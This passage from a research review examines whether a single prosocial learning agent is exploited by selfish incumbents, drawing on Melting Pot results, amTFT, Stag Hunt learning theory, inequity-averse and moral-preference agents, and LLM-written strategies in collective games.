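and its partner receives 1 + 3x − y. The agent's payoff minus its partner's is 4(y − x), so whichever of them is more cooperative gets less and drops out. The same calculation gives 2(y − x) in this Stag Hunt and 3(y − x) in this version of Chicken. If the two are exactly equal, the agent that fired the beam stays.

A very cooperative visitor would therefore lose most of its rounds even among cooperators, if they carry a few more defection tokens than it does. A visitor that loses every round can play at most five rounds in an episode and earn at most 15 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The prosocial visitors' returns of about 6 are consistent with this. In self-play, someone also has to drop out after each round, but the losses are spread across the group.

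This rule also affects how to interpret the Stag Hunt result. A visitor earns at most 2 from a round with a pure hare hunter, so the selfish OPRE agent needed at least 13 rounds to collect its 26.4. A prosocial agent that arrived with any stag tokens would have lost every round and played no more than five. Much of the 24-point gap may therefore come from being out of the game rather than from hunting stag without a partner. A hare hunter also always survives a round with a stag hunter, but might drop out after a round with another hare hunter. The other agents therefore probably gain from a lone stag hunter in this version, although nobody does in the simple payoff table.

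*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes another obstacle in its revised Prisoner's Dilemma. When most agents gather cooperation tokens, the tokens often run out, which makes it hard to score well by cooperating. The same shortage could have affected the 2021 version.

Shared reward also appears to have made agents less adaptable in general. In the Pure Coordination game, all eight agents do best by choosing the same colour and none prefers a particular colour, so there is nothing to exploit. A lone prosocial visitor still earned less than a selfish one in all nine comparisons (three colours and three algorithms). The largest gap was with A3C, where a selfish visitor earned 2.7 and a prosocial one earned 0.8. This may be because a group reward is harder to learn from.

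Leibo and colleagues say prosocial agents did poorly in Stag Hunt and in Bach or Stravinsky because they learned only to cooperate in training, which left them exploitable by defectors. That is plausible for Stag Hunt, given the drop-out rule, but less convincing for Bach or Stravinsky. When seven background agents all chose Bach, the prosocial OPRE visitor earned 1.6 and the selfish one earned 8.9. The prosocial visitor's low score is better described as failed coordination than as exploitation, because two agents who choose differently both earn nothing.

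### When prosocial agents are the majority

Resident scenarios don't test a lone agent, but they indicate how many uncooperative agents a prosocial group can tolerate.

| Game and group | A3C | V-MPO | OPRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, self-play | 7.1 / 20.0 | 7.3 / 18.6 | 7.1 / 22.8 |
| Six with two unfamiliar cooperators | 10.7 / 13.7 | 10.8 / 13.8 | 10.8 / 11.9 |
| Six with two defectors | 7.4 / 6.3 | 7.0 / 6.2 | 7.3 / 6.6 |
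| Commons Harvest: Open, self-play | 16.1 / 51.2 | 16.3 / 65.7 | 16.2 / 64.0 |
| Fourteen with two unsustainable harvesters | 16.1 / 16.4 | 16.2 / 24.5 | 16.1 / 23.7 |
| Ten with six unsustainable harvesters | 16.7 / 5.5 | 15.9 / 13.4 | 16.7 / 10.4 |
| Clean Up, self-play | 0.0 / 36.9 | 0.0 / 188.6 | 0.0 / 72.8 |
| Four with three free-riders | 0.0 / 3.5 | 0.0 / 28.4 | 0.0 / 18.7 |

Two defectors among eight agents cancelled the benefit of cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Prosocial A3C agents earned 20.0 in self-play and 6.3 with two defectors present, slightly less than selfish agents earned with two defectors present. The agents could recognise one another by colour, so in principle the six prosocial agents could have avoided the defectors and interacted with each other.

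But defection caused only part of this loss. The prosocial A3C agents' score still fell to 13.7 when the two strangers cooperated. They therefore lost 6.3 points from playing with strangers and a further 7.4 when the strangers defected. Unfamiliarity accounted for most of the OPRE agents' loss, 10.9 of 16.2 points.

Commons Harvest: Open is the original orchard without rooms. Selfish groups earned about 16 in every case, presumably because they stripped the trees themselves and left little for the background agents to take. Without background agents, prosocial groups earned between three and four times as much as selfish groups. Their advantage shrank when two of the sixteen agents were unsustainable harvesters, and under A3C it almost disappeared. With six unsustainable harvesters, prosocial groups earned less than selfish groups under all three algorithms. The background agents in these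 scenarios also fire their beams readily, so the prosocial agents may have lost harvesting time as well as apples.

In Clean Up, where apples grow only if somebody cleans the river, selfish groups never learned to clean and earned no reward. Prosocial groups earned some reward even when three of the seven agents were free-riders. The free-riders presumably gained too, but this isn't exploitation, because the prosocial agents did better than selfish agents would have. The 2021 suite has no Clean Up scenario with one focal agent, so it doesn't show whether a single cleaner would also do better.

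The fall from 188.6 to 28.4 under V-MPO cannot be attributed entirely to the free-riders. In the universalization test, seven copies of one prosocial V-MPO agent earned only 13.5. These agents had probably divided the work during training, with some cleaning and others harvesting, so four chosen at random might include too few cleaners whether or not free-riders were present.

### What the background agents gained

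Leibo and colleagues also reported the average return of the background agents, which helps show whether anyone gained from the prosocial agents' restraint. They did not report it for purely competitive games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, or for resident scenarios, which have few background agents to average over.

Background agents earned more, on average, alongside prosocial agents than selfish ones. The exceptions were the Chemistry games, where agents must keep chains of reactions going, and Collaborative Cooking, where they prepare food together. Prosocial agents had learned these games badly, perhaps because of the "lazy agent" problem, so they earned little and did little to help the background agents.

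The largest reported benefit was in Chicken, where prosocial agents greatly increased the background agents' returns. They also slightly increased inequality among the background agents, probably because only some of them found a prosocial partner to exploit. Together with the lone visitors' low returns, these results are reasonably strong evidence of exploitation.

However, the average combines different kinds of scenarios. In one Chicken scenario, a single visitor joins seven doves. Selfish A3C visitors earned 70.2 by preying on the doves, while prosocial ones earned 26.4, a little more than in self-play. The doves were surely better off with the prosocial visitor, but only because it didn't prey on them. This meets the definition of exploitation used so far, even though no one harmed the prosocial visitor. It gave up an illegitimate gain, and a developer who wants a safer agent should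 welcome that loss.

The same caution applies to the Prisoner's Dilemma. In its three scenarios with a lone visitor, the background agents all cooperate, either unconditionally or until someone defects on them. None of the three puts a single prosocial agent among seven defectors, which is the case that matters most here. A selfish visitor can harm these background agents, so they may earn more with a prosocial visitor even if they don't exploit it.

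### Closer tests in Melting Pot 2.0

Agapiou and colleagues expanded the suite to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios, including several that put one visitor among agents that never cooperate. Readers can work out from the rules of these scenarios whether anyone would gain from the visitor's cooperation. The middle column below shows what a visitor immediately loses by cooperating.

| Game and background agents | Cost to the visitor | Gain to a background agent |
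|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, one defector | Gets 0 instead of 1 | Gets 5 instead of 1 |
| Gift Refinements, agents that never give | Loses a token worth 1 | Receives three tokens worth 1 each |
| Coins, one agent that takes every coin | Leaves a coin worth 1 | Avoids a loss of 2 |
| Externality Mushrooms, four selfish eaters | Gets 0.4 instead of 1 | Gets 0.4 instead of 0 |
| Boat Race, five agents that never paddle | Pays a penalty of 0.5 | Nothing, as the boat goes no faster |
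| Coop Mining, agents that mine only iron | Earns nothing from gold mined alone | Only the iron the visitor leaves |

The first four can produce exploitation. Boat Race and Coop Mining mainly test whether an agent notices that nobody will join it, so a low score there would suggest failed coordination.

Externality Mushrooms comes closest to the situation of one restrained agent in a group. Five agents look for mushrooms, and each colour divides its reward differently:

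| Mushroom | Eater gets | Each other agent gets | Total | Steps to digest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Green | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 | 5 |
| Blue | 0 | 0.75 | 3 | 10 |

An agent can't move while it digests. Orange mushrooms reduce the eater's reward by 0.1 and may destroy red ones. The relevant scenario, SC1, puts one focal agent among four that prefer red mushrooms. If the focal agent eats a green mushroom instead of a red one, it loses 0.6 in reward and five steps of time, while the other four gain 1.6 in total. An agent trained on group reward might even prefer blue mushrooms, which give the group the most reward per mushroom but give the eater nothing.

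Eating any mushroom may make a red one grow back, but green mushrooms grow back only after someone eats a green or a blue one. If all five agents eat only red mushrooms, the supply runs out and nobody earns anything more, so even a selfish visitor should eat some green ones. A lone cooperator may therefore do better than it would by joining the defectors, and in this respect the game is closer to Chicken than to the Prisoner's Dilemma.

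The designers expect a good visitor to earn less than the background agents, so lower earnings alone would not be evidence of exploitation. Agapiou and colleagues plot each scenario's results as learning curves, but they draw no conclusion about this scenario in their written summary.

In another game, Factory of the Commons, one machine turns a blue cube into an apple and a replacement cube, while another uses up the cube to make two apples. In one scenario, the two background agents use only the second, wasteful machine. The designers recommend that the lone visitor work sustainably out of their sight and guard its own cubes, since restraint is of little use if the others can take what it saves.

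Prosocial agents again did worse than selfish ones on average across the suite, but they performed best in Clean Up, the Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt and two of the orchard games. Their success in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt is surprising given the 2021 visitor results. It may be partly because both agents now leave the game after a round (for 50 steps in the eight-agent versions and 5 in the two-agent ones), so the more cooperative agent no longer sits out alone. The expanded suite also has many scenarios with conditional cooperators, who reward cooperation. It isn't clear how much each change contributed.

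### High scores without cooperation

Twenty-three teams entered a 2023 contest based on Melting Pot. In the final phase, each team could submit up to three entries, which the organisers tested on 51 scenarios that the teams hadn't seen. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) analysed the results to find out whether the successful entries were also the cooperative ones.

The researchers fitted a statistical model to the scores to infer a profile of abilities for each entry. In the model, each scenario places certain demands on an agent's prosocial abilities, and the chance of success rises as the agent's ability exceeds the demand. The model also estimates how well an entry does when a scenario makes no such demands.

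Entries with better prosocial abilities sometimes scored higher, but not consistently, and some low-scoring entries were better at cooperating than entries ranked above them. The top entries tended to do especially well where cooperation wasn't needed. The organisers reported that the winner used hard-coded behaviour for particular games. Tešić and colleagues suggest that at least one leading team may have concentrated on conditions that didn't require cooperation, although they can't establish what the teams intended.

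Their findings depend on how well the labels describe what each scenario requires, and they recommend improving those labels. The contest also mixed visitor and resident scenarios, so it provides little evidence about lone agents in particular. But it does reinforce a concern about the main score, which counts only the focal agents' returns. An entry can improve its score by taking from the background agents, so a developer who selected agents by score alone might choose the less cooperative ones.

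### How a retrained agent would differ

The prosocial agents in these tests trained from the start in groups where everyone shared rewards, and they first met selfish strangers in the test itself. A developer who retrains one agent in an established population starts with a policy that already works there and can let the agent practise among the same incumbents, so it should at least learn how they behave. Melting Pot may therefore overstate the loss for such an agent, because some of the measured loss comes from unfamiliarity rather than from prosociality.

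The loss may also be larger, because the selfish visitors had not trained with the background population either and were often far from a best response. Among the seven hare hunters, selfish agents earned between 20.8 and 28.6, whereas the exploiter that had trained with them earned 54.4. A selfish agent that has converged in its own population is more like the exploiter, so its payoff can fall further when its developer retrains it.

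A more direct experiment could start with an exploiter that had converged among a frozen background population. A researcher could retrain it in the same scenario with weight on the background agents' rewards, then compare both sides' returns before and after. Training a second copy for the same extra time on its own reward would separate the effect of the new objective from that of more practice. Leibo and colleagues suggest training exploiters that share rewards with one another to better estimate what is achievable in Clean Up and Commons Harvest: Open. But a lone agent has no other focal agents to share with, so its new objective would have to include the background agents' rewards.

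## Experiments in which the other agents keep learning

Incumbents may keep learning after a developer changes one agent. The best-response argument is then not enough to predict the outcome, because the agent's new policy can change the incumbents' policies. They may learn that the agent never retaliates and take more from it over time. They may also learn that cooperating with the agent increases their own reward, in which case a prosocial agent could earn more than a baseline agent would.

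An incumbent trained on its own reward tends to learn whatever behaviour earns it the most alongside the changed agent, so the outcome depends on whether that agent's behaviour makes cooperation or defection more profitable. Several influential experiments on this question, run between 2017 and 2024, used small neural networks trained from scratch. Newer algorithms may be faster at finding either cooperation or ways to exploit it.

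### Coins and Pong

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, studied two two-player games. In Coins, the agents move around a five-by-five board where coins appear in two colours, one for each agent. An agent earns 1 point for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. The pair does best if each agent takes only its own coins. In their version of the video game Pong, a player that scores earns 1 point and its opponent loses 2, so the pair does best if nobody scores.

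Agents that trained together on their own rewards learned to take every coin and to play Pong to win. Agents that trained on the sum of both rewards learned to leave each other's coins and to hit the ball gently back and forth, but they had no defence against a selfish partner. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore combined the two learned policies into one strategy, approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT). amTFT starts by cooperating, switches to the selfish policy for a while if its partner profits from cheating, and then cooperates again.

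These are the average scores in Coins of the agent named on the left:

| | Partner always cooperates | Partner always defects | Partner plays amTFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 68 | −56 | 65 |
| Always defects | 109 | 2 | 32 |
| amTFT | 69 | −14 | 63 |

When paired with a defector, the unconditional cooperator gets −56, where a baseline agent would get 2, and the defector gets 109 instead of 2. The defector exploits amTFT much less: amTFT loses 16 points compared with the baseline, and the defector gains 30. The last column matters more for a partner that can learn. A partner paired with amTFT earns 65 by cooperating and 32 by defecting, while one paired with an unconditional cooperator earns 68 by cooperating and 109 by defecting.

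The Pong results are less clear. Against a defector, an unconditional cooperator scored −26, amTFT scored −11, and another defector scored −7, so amTFT again lost less than the unconditional cooperator. But the published figures are inconsistent on whether amTFT's partner gained by cooperating. In one set, the partner gained 2.5 points by cooperating, while in the full tournament it scored −4 whether it cooperated or defected.

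### How amTFT decides when to stop cooperating

In a game of many small moves, no single move counts as defection. amTFT estimates instead how much its partner gained by departing from the cooperative policy:

1. It compares the partner's move with the move that the cooperative policy would have made. If they match, the gain is zero.
2. If they differ, it simulates many copies of the game. In half of them the partner makes its actual move, and in the other half it makes the cooperative one. Both agents cooperate from then on. The difference in the partner's average reward is its gain.
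3. It adds up the gains. Once the total passes a threshold, it switches to the selfish policy for k steps.
4. It chooses k by further simulation, so that the partner loses more than α times what it gained, where α is greater than 1. It then resets the total to zero and cooperates again, whatever the partner did in the meantime.

As an invented example, suppose the partner gained 1 point by taking a coin, α is 2, and each step of mutual defection gives the partner 0.1 points less than mutual cooperation would. amTFT would then have to defect for more than 20 steps. A higher threshold makes amTFT more tolerant of errors in its estimates, but also lets a partner gain more by defecting before amTFT retaliates.

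The researchers compared amTFT with a simpler rule that switches to permanent defection as soon as the partner makes a move the cooperative policy wouldn't have made. In Coins, two agents using the simpler rule scored 2 each, the same as two defectors. A cooperative partner can take a different route to the same coin, which triggers defection under the simpler rule. amTFT continues to cooperate because the different route doesn't benefit the partner.

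Lerer and Peysakhovich also prove that, with exact estimates and no noise, a partner does best to cooperate whenever amTFT is cooperating. The proof mainly requires that the partner lose more from permanent mutual defection than the most it could gain from cheating once, with a small adjustment for discounting. That condition may be hard to meet in a large group, because each incumbent may lose very little if, for example, one of eight agents stops cooperating.

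amTFT also needs something to withhold. In Coins its selfish policy takes the partner's coins, which costs the partner 2 points each time, so a developer who had forbidden the agent to harm others couldn't use it there. Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that in many economic settings the alternative to cooperation is simply to stop trading with the partner, which a ban on harm would probably allow.

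### New learners and fixed teachers

The partners in the tournament had fixed policies. To test a partner that learns, Lerer and Peysakhovich paired a new selfish agent, which learned Coins from scratch, with a "teacher" whose policy was fixed. The learner came to exploit a purely cooperative teacher by taking every coin. It also learned to take every coin when the teacher was selfish, though more slowly, because the teacher reached most coins first. It learned to cooperate when the teacher used amTFT.

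The researchers present these results as learning curves. The tournament scores for the matching pairs of policies give a rough idea of where each pairing would end up if the learner became as skilled as the trained agents:

| Teacher | What the learner comes to do | Teacher's score | Learner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Takes every coin | −56 | 109 |
| Always defects | Takes every coin | 2 | 2 |
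| amTFT | Leaves the teacher's coins | 69 | 65 |

Compared with a selfish teacher, an unconditional cooperator would earn the developer 58 fewer points, while amTFT would earn 67 more. Against a partner that never stopped defecting, amTFT would have earned 16 fewer points than the selfish teacher. A strategy that does slightly worse than selfishness against agents that always defect can therefore do much better than selfishness when the other agents keep learning.

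It's less certain that amTFT would get an established defector to cooperate. The learner in this experiment began by moving mostly at random, so it had many chances to experience the results of leaving a coin alone. An agent that has already settled on taking every coin will seldom try anything else. The experiment also had only one learner and one game. The researchers tried it in Pong, but their learning algorithm became unstable under the discounting the experiment required.

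Another of their experiments suggests that learners rarely find conditional cooperation without a fixed teacher. They trained pairs of simple agents on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent remembered the previous round, so it could learn tit for tat, and each game started as if both had just cooperated. The agents reliably learned to cooperate only when the researchers removed the dilemma by changing the payoffs so that cooperation was the better move whatever the partner did.

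amTFT must be able to see its partner's moves and simulate their consequences. The same two researchers dropped this requirement in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, which deals with games where a partner's actions are partly hidden or hard to interpret. Their agent looks only at its own past rewards. It cooperates while its average reward is above a threshold and defects when the average falls below it. In Coins, a cooperator earns 68 beside another cooperator and −56 beside a defector, so a threshold between the two would separate them well over a long game.

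However, an agent can't tell from its rewards alone why it did badly, and it may mistake a run of bad luck for a partner's defection. In the eight-agent orchard, a poor harvest could be due to any of the seven incumbents, or to none of them.

### Leading a partner to the stag

Unconditional prosociality can be enough if the game is a Stag Hunt. Peysakhovich and Lerer analyse a general version with four payoffs. Each agent gets h if both hunt stag and m if both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, it gets g and the hare hunter gets c. The game is a generalised Stag Hunt if

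h > c ≥ m > g.

In their model, each agent holds a belief p, the probability that its partner will hunt stag. It chooses whichever action looks better given that belief, then adjusts the belief towards what the partner actually did. If both agents are optimistic enough at the start, they hunt stag and become more optimistic. If both are too pessimistic, they hunt hare and become more pessimistic. An agent that gives its partner's reward weight a hunts stag when p is above

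p* = [(m − g) − a(c − g)] / (h + m − g − c).

A larger a lowers this threshold, so joint hunting results from a wider range of starting beliefs. At a = (m − g)/(c − g) the threshold reaches zero, and hunting stag is at least as good for the agent as hunting hare, whatever it believes. Its partner then sees it hunt stag every time and eventually joins it. The theorem is that if either agent is prosocial enough, joint hunting is the only interior attractor, meaning the only outcome learning can settle on from starting beliefs that rule out neither action.

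How much prosociality this takes varies widely. Both games below pay 4 for a joint hunt and 0 for hunting alone, and a selfish agent needs p above 0.5 in either game.

| Payoff for hunting hare | p* at a = 0.25 | p* at a = 0.5 | Weight at which p* reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 whatever the other does | 0.375 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3 if the other hunts stag, 1 if not | 0.125 | Below zero | 1/3 |

In the first game, hunting alone does not benefit the partner, so the guarantee covers only a completely selfless agent. In the second, hunting alone raises the partner's payoff from 1 to 3, so a weight of one third is enough for the guarantee to apply.

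The prosocial agent still loses out while its partner learns. Suppose that in the second game the selfish partner starts with a belief of 0.2 that the agent will hunt, and closes a tenth of the gap between that belief and 1 each time it sees the agent hunt. The belief passes 0.5 after five rounds. In those rounds the agent gets 0 instead of 1 and the partner gets 3 instead of 1, so the partner temporarily exploits the agent. From the sixth round both get 4, and the agent recovers its loss in two rounds. If the partner closed only a hundredth of the gap each time, the agent would hunt alone for 47 rounds. If the partner never learned, the loss would never end, and Peysakhovich and Lerer accept that selfish play is better when the partner adapts too little.

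The experiments compared pairs of learning agents in which both were selfish, one was prosocial, or both were prosocial. The prosocial agents used a = 0.5. In the simplest game, the reward was 2 for a joint hunt and always 1 for hunting hare, while the penalty for hunting alone varied. The theorem guarantees nothing at this weight, because the threshold doesn't reach zero until a = 1. Even so, making one agent prosocial raised the chance of a joint hunt almost as much as making both prosocial.

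The grid-world games gave mixed results. In one, also called Harvest but unrelated to the orchard game, an agent gets 1 point for picking a young plant, while a mature plant gives both agents 2 points whoever picks it. A single prosocial agent earned more than a selfish agent did in its place, except when the risk of waiting was very high. Even agents that moved at random sometimes found mature plants, and once one agent waited, the other could easily learn to wait too.

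In the second game, the agents each earned 5 points if they stepped on a stag at the same moment, but an agent that stepped on it alone lost points. The stag moved towards whichever agent was nearer. Making only one agent prosocial helped little, because the agent being chased usually met the stag alone and learned to avoid it. In a version where the stag ran away, the agents never learned to hunt it, even with fairly large penalties for failure, because an agent can't lead its partner to an outcome that neither finds while exploring.

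A prosocial agent also helped in a game where two agents earned 1 point for each step they took together along a path. If one left the path, the other received a penalty that grew with the number of steps taken. The same general pattern appeared in a version of Pong with similar rewards, where the agents learned from screen pixels.

### Too many partners to lead

Peysakhovich and Lerer then put five agents in a network. Each agent chose one action per round and played the Stag Hunt with all its neighbours. In a star network, where four agents connect only to a fifth in the centre, making the central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that the whole group would hunt stag. When all five agents were connected to one another, a single prosocial agent had little influence.

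The payoffs explain much of the difference. With payoffs of 2 for a joint hunt, 1 for hare and 0 for hunting alone, a selfish agent hunts only if it expects at least half its neighbours to hunt. An outer agent in the star has only the central agent as a neighbour, so it has enough reason to hunt once it expects the central agent to hunt. In the fully connected group, a single hunter makes up a quarter of each other agent's neighbours, which is too few. A harsher penalty for hunting alone raises the required share further.

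The five agents did worse still in a weak-link game, where each chose an effort from 0 to 5 and received

A × (the lowest effort in the group) − (its own effort).

If the other four make no effort, an agent that chooses an effort of 5 loses 5 points and nobody gains, so this is purely a coordination failure. Caring about the others doesn't help, because an agent's extra effort benefits them only if that agent alone was holding the group back. Even when all five agents were prosocial and the multiplier A was large, the group coordinated poorly.

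A developer who retrains one agent in a large population will usually face a situation closer to the fully connected network than to the star. The agent may have more influence if many incumbents deal mainly with it, as they might with a shared scheduling or payment service.

### Why the theorem fails in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the temptation payoff is higher than the reward for mutual cooperation, so h > c doesn't hold. A sufficiently prosocial agent still cooperates every time, and its selfish partner comes to expect this, as in the Stag Hunt. But the partner's best reply is now to defect, so the same learning process that leads it to cooperate in the Stag Hunt leads it to exploit the agent here. More learning only makes the partner more certain that the agent will cooperate.

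Conditional cooperation can change this because it lowers what the partner earns by defecting. Suppose each agent in Coins chooses between amTFT and permanent defection. Two amTFT agents score 63 each, a defector beside amTFT scores 32, two defectors score 2 each, and amTFT beside a defector scores −14. Since 63 > 32 > 2 > −14, this choice is a generalised Stag Hunt. A selfish agent limited to these two strategies should choose amTFT if it thinks its partner has more than about a 34% chance of doing the same. A learning partner isn't limited to these strategies, but the calculation suggests that a developer facing a Prisoner's Dilemma should care more about how the agent responds to others than about how much weight it gives them.

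### Small minorities in groups of learners

Few experiments have placed a small prosocial minority in a larger group of learning agents and reported what the minority earned. Hughes and colleagues came close with five agents in Harvest, the orchard game, where any agent could pay 1 point to fine another 50. They gave some agents an aversion to inequality. In a one-shot game, the objective of such an agent is

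r_i − (α/4) × (the total by which others are ahead of it) − (β/4) × (the total by which it is ahead of others),

where r_i is its own reward. (This α is unrelated to the one in amTFT.) The researchers compare the α term to envy and the β term to guilt.

A single envious agent among five was enough to make the harvest sustainable. It fined agents that took too many apples, and they learned to take fewer. It issued fines because they reduced its envy penalty by more than the points it lost. Suppose α is 5 and β is 0 in the formula, and each of the other four agents is 10 points ahead. If the envious agent fines one of them, it loses 1 point and falls 11 points behind the other three, but it is no longer behind the one it fined. Its envy penalty drops from 50 to 41.25, so after subtracting the lost point, it is 7.75 points better off by its own objective.

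This agent was not prosocial in the usual sense, since it worked by harming others. The fines also used up much of the group's reward. Hughes and colleagues report the group's return but not the envious agent's, so their results don't show whether the agent that policed the orchard ended up better or worse off than a selfish agent would have. The results do show that one agent can change how four learners behave if it has a strong enough sanction, but a ban on harmful actions would take that sanction away.

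Guilty agents, which are closer to the ordinary idea of a prosocial agent, succeeded in the river-cleaning game only when they made up a large share of the group. The researchers call them "quite exploitable". A lone guilty agent may also have no reason to start cleaning, because while the river is dirty nobody earns anything, so nobody is ahead and the guilt penalty is zero.

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, trained populations of 30 agents with varied preferences about how reward should be shared. They didn't isolate a prosocial minority or report what one earned. Their nearest evidence comes from two populations in which most agents were strongly prosocial. They expressed each agent's preference as a target angle. At 45°, the target is for the others to earn as much on average as the agent does, and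 at 75°, almost four times as much. Agents with higher target angles earned less relative to the others in both an orchard game and a river-cleaning game.

That is weak evidence of exploitation, because an agent with a target of 75° is trying to earn less than the others. The agents around it were also mostly prosocial, so the result provides little evidence about what selfish learners would do to it.

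### Moral agents that choose their partners

If agents can choose whom to deal with, cooperators might find each other and avoid defectors. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, tested this with sixteen agents that learned together over 30,000 episodes. In each episode, every agent saw the others' latest moves, chose one of them as a partner and played a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. The study included selfish agents, four prosocial types and four antisocial types whose goals were the opposite of the prosocial ones.

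| Prosocial type | What its training rewards or penalises |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Rewards a higher total payoff for the two players |
| Deontological | Penalises defecting against an agent whose last move was to cooperate |
| Virtue-equality | Rewards equal payoffs |
| Virtue-kindness | Rewards every act of cooperation |

Each population contained eight agents of one type and one of each of the other eight types. The population with eight selfish agents comes closest to the case of a lone prosocial agent, although it had four prosocial agents, each of a different type. Its selfish agents learned to defect almost all the time. They often chose deontological, kind and utilitarian agents as partners and exploited them, so partner choice gave the selfish agents easier access to victims. Their defection didn't make them unpopular with most of the other agents.

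Across the nine populations, prosocial agents generally earned less from the game than selfish and antisocial ones. Tennant and colleagues didn't rerun a population with a selfish agent in place of a prosocial one, so we don't know how large the loss was relative to that baseline. But any round in which an agent cooperates with a defector meets both conditions for exploitation, if we ignore effects on later rounds.

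Only virtue-equality agents had a lasting influence on selfish learners, and only in large numbers. In the population with eight virtue-equality agents, the single selfish agent cooperated about 40% of the time. Among eight utilitarians, the selfish agent cooperated more at first, but its rate fell to about 10% in the second half of training. Among eight kind agents, it mostly defected. This is probably because equality-seeking agents have an incentive to match their partner's move, since mutual cooperation and mutual defection both give equal payoffs. A selfish agent therefore can't count on them to cooperate while it defects. Kind agents cooperate whatever their partner does, like the cooperative teacher in Coins.

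The deontological agents earned the least, partly because of the partners they chose. When they were in the majority, they tended to pick antisocial agents that repeatedly defected against them. Their training penalised them 5 points for defecting against a cooperator and gave them nothing for any other outcome. All the agents moved at random 5% of the time, and half of those moves would be defections. A deontological agent that chose a cooperator could therefore expect a penalty of about 0.125 points per round. Choosing a defector avoided this risk, and the points the deontological agent lost in the game didn't count in its training.

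The rule did not require the agents to cooperate with defectors either, but they learned to cooperate with almost everyone. A developer who trains an agent with a narrow penalty for harming others should therefore keep some weight on the agent's own reward, and check both which partners the agent seeks out and how it treats them.

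## Language-model agents in mixed populations

The agents in the experiments so far learned one game from scratch. A language-model agent already has habits from general training and can play a new game once it reads the rules in a prompt. It may cooperate because of that training, because it was instructed to be altruistic, or because it was fine-tuned, which means trained further for a narrower purpose. Only fine-tuning resembles the retraining of a deployed agent, but the experiments below rely on general training and instructions.

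Researchers often use copies of one model for several of the incumbents, and these copies tend to make the same mistakes at the same time. The models' weights stay fixed during a game, but each agent can read the history of play and respond to a cooperative neighbour within a few rounds. In some studies the agents can also talk, vote or sign contracts.

To show exploitation, a study must report the payoffs of both sides, with and without the cooperative agent, and few of these studies do. In the river game that Guo and colleagues gave to five language models, a single cooperator kept the apples growing to its own detriment. Larger experiments have mostly measured how well the whole group did.

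### Hundreds of agents and one total

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three games. Half the prompts asked for a "Collective" strategy, using words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and half for a "Selfish" one. Each model described its strategy in plain language and then turned it into a program. The researchers collected 512 programs for each combination of model, attitude and game, and ran them for 20 rounds in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. The agents could not communicate, and each saw only how many agents had cooperated in the previous round.

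The games work as follows:

- Public goods: each agent keeps one unit or puts it in a pot, which doubles and goes to everyone in equal shares.
- Collective risk: everyone receives 2 units if at least half the group contributes, and an agent that does not contribute keeps 1 unit either way.
- Common pool: a defector takes twice as much from a shared stock as a cooperator does, and whatever they leave regrows.

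The researchers varied the mix of Collective and Selfish programs and ran each mix 200 times. They reported only the group's total reward, so readers cannot tell who was exploited. In the public-goods game, for example, each contribution adds exactly 1 unit to the total, whoever makes it, so readers can work out how many contributions the group made but not which agents made them.

The table below shows what each agent would earn under the games' rules over 20 rounds if one agent always cooperated and all the others always defected. The figures in brackets are what each would earn if that agent defected too.

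| Game | Group size | Lone cooperator | Each defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 10 (20) | 30 (20) |
| Public goods | 64 | 0.6 (20) | 20.6 (20) |
| Collective risk | 4 or 64 | 0 (20) | 20 (20) |
| Common pool | 4 | 3.1 (4) | 6.2 (4) |
| Common pool | 64 | 2.0 (4) | 4.1 (4) |

The defectors exploit the cooperator in the public-goods and common-pool games. In the collective-risk game, one contributor is too few to reach the threshold, so nobody gains and coordination fails. The cooperator's loss is smallest in the four-agent common-pool game. If all four agents defect, they destroy the stock in the first round, whereas one cooperator's restraint leaves an eighth of it to regrow. The cooperator gives up less than a quarter of its return, and each defector's return rises by more than half.

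The programs the models wrote were less extreme than this. In the public-goods game, the average Collective program from Claude or GPT behaved most like an agent that contributes if at least one of the three others contributed in the previous round. Gemini's behaved most like an agent that contributes only if all three did. Among three permanent defectors, either agent would contribute once, lose half a unit and stop. An instruction to be altruistic therefore often produced a conditional cooperator, which is much harder to exploit than an unconditional one.

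The Selfish programs also varied by model. Groups made up entirely of Gemini's Selfish programs did well in the public-goods game because those programs often contributed. Groups with a majority of GPT's Selfish programs did almost as badly as the rules allow. So a lone cooperator's loss would depend partly on which model wrote the incumbents' programs.

### When users imitate successful neighbours

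Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users, each of whom chose a model and an attitude. The users' agents played in random groups of 4 or 64. Each user then looked at one other user, picked at random, and copied that user's choices with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(the other's payoff − own payoff))),

where payoffs run from 0 to 1. Users do not simply copy whoever earns most. A user copies an equally successful peer half the time, and one with the largest possible advantage 73% of the time. Occasional random changes kept every option in play. These are the averages at the end of 2,000 generations:

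| | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective users, groups of 4 | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| Collective users, groups of 64 | 11% | 9% | 19% |
| Welfare, groups of 4 | 65% | 57% | 91% |
| Welfare, groups of 64 | 4% | 23% | 15% |

Welfare is 0% at the lowest total the game allows and 100% at the highest. The researchers suggest that small groups help because some happen to contain only Collective users, and these groups do well enough that other users imitate them. If half the users are Collective, this happens in about one in sixteen groups of four, but almost never in groups of 64. The explanation is plausible even if Collective users usually earn less than the Selfish users in their own group, but the study does not report the two types' earnings separately.

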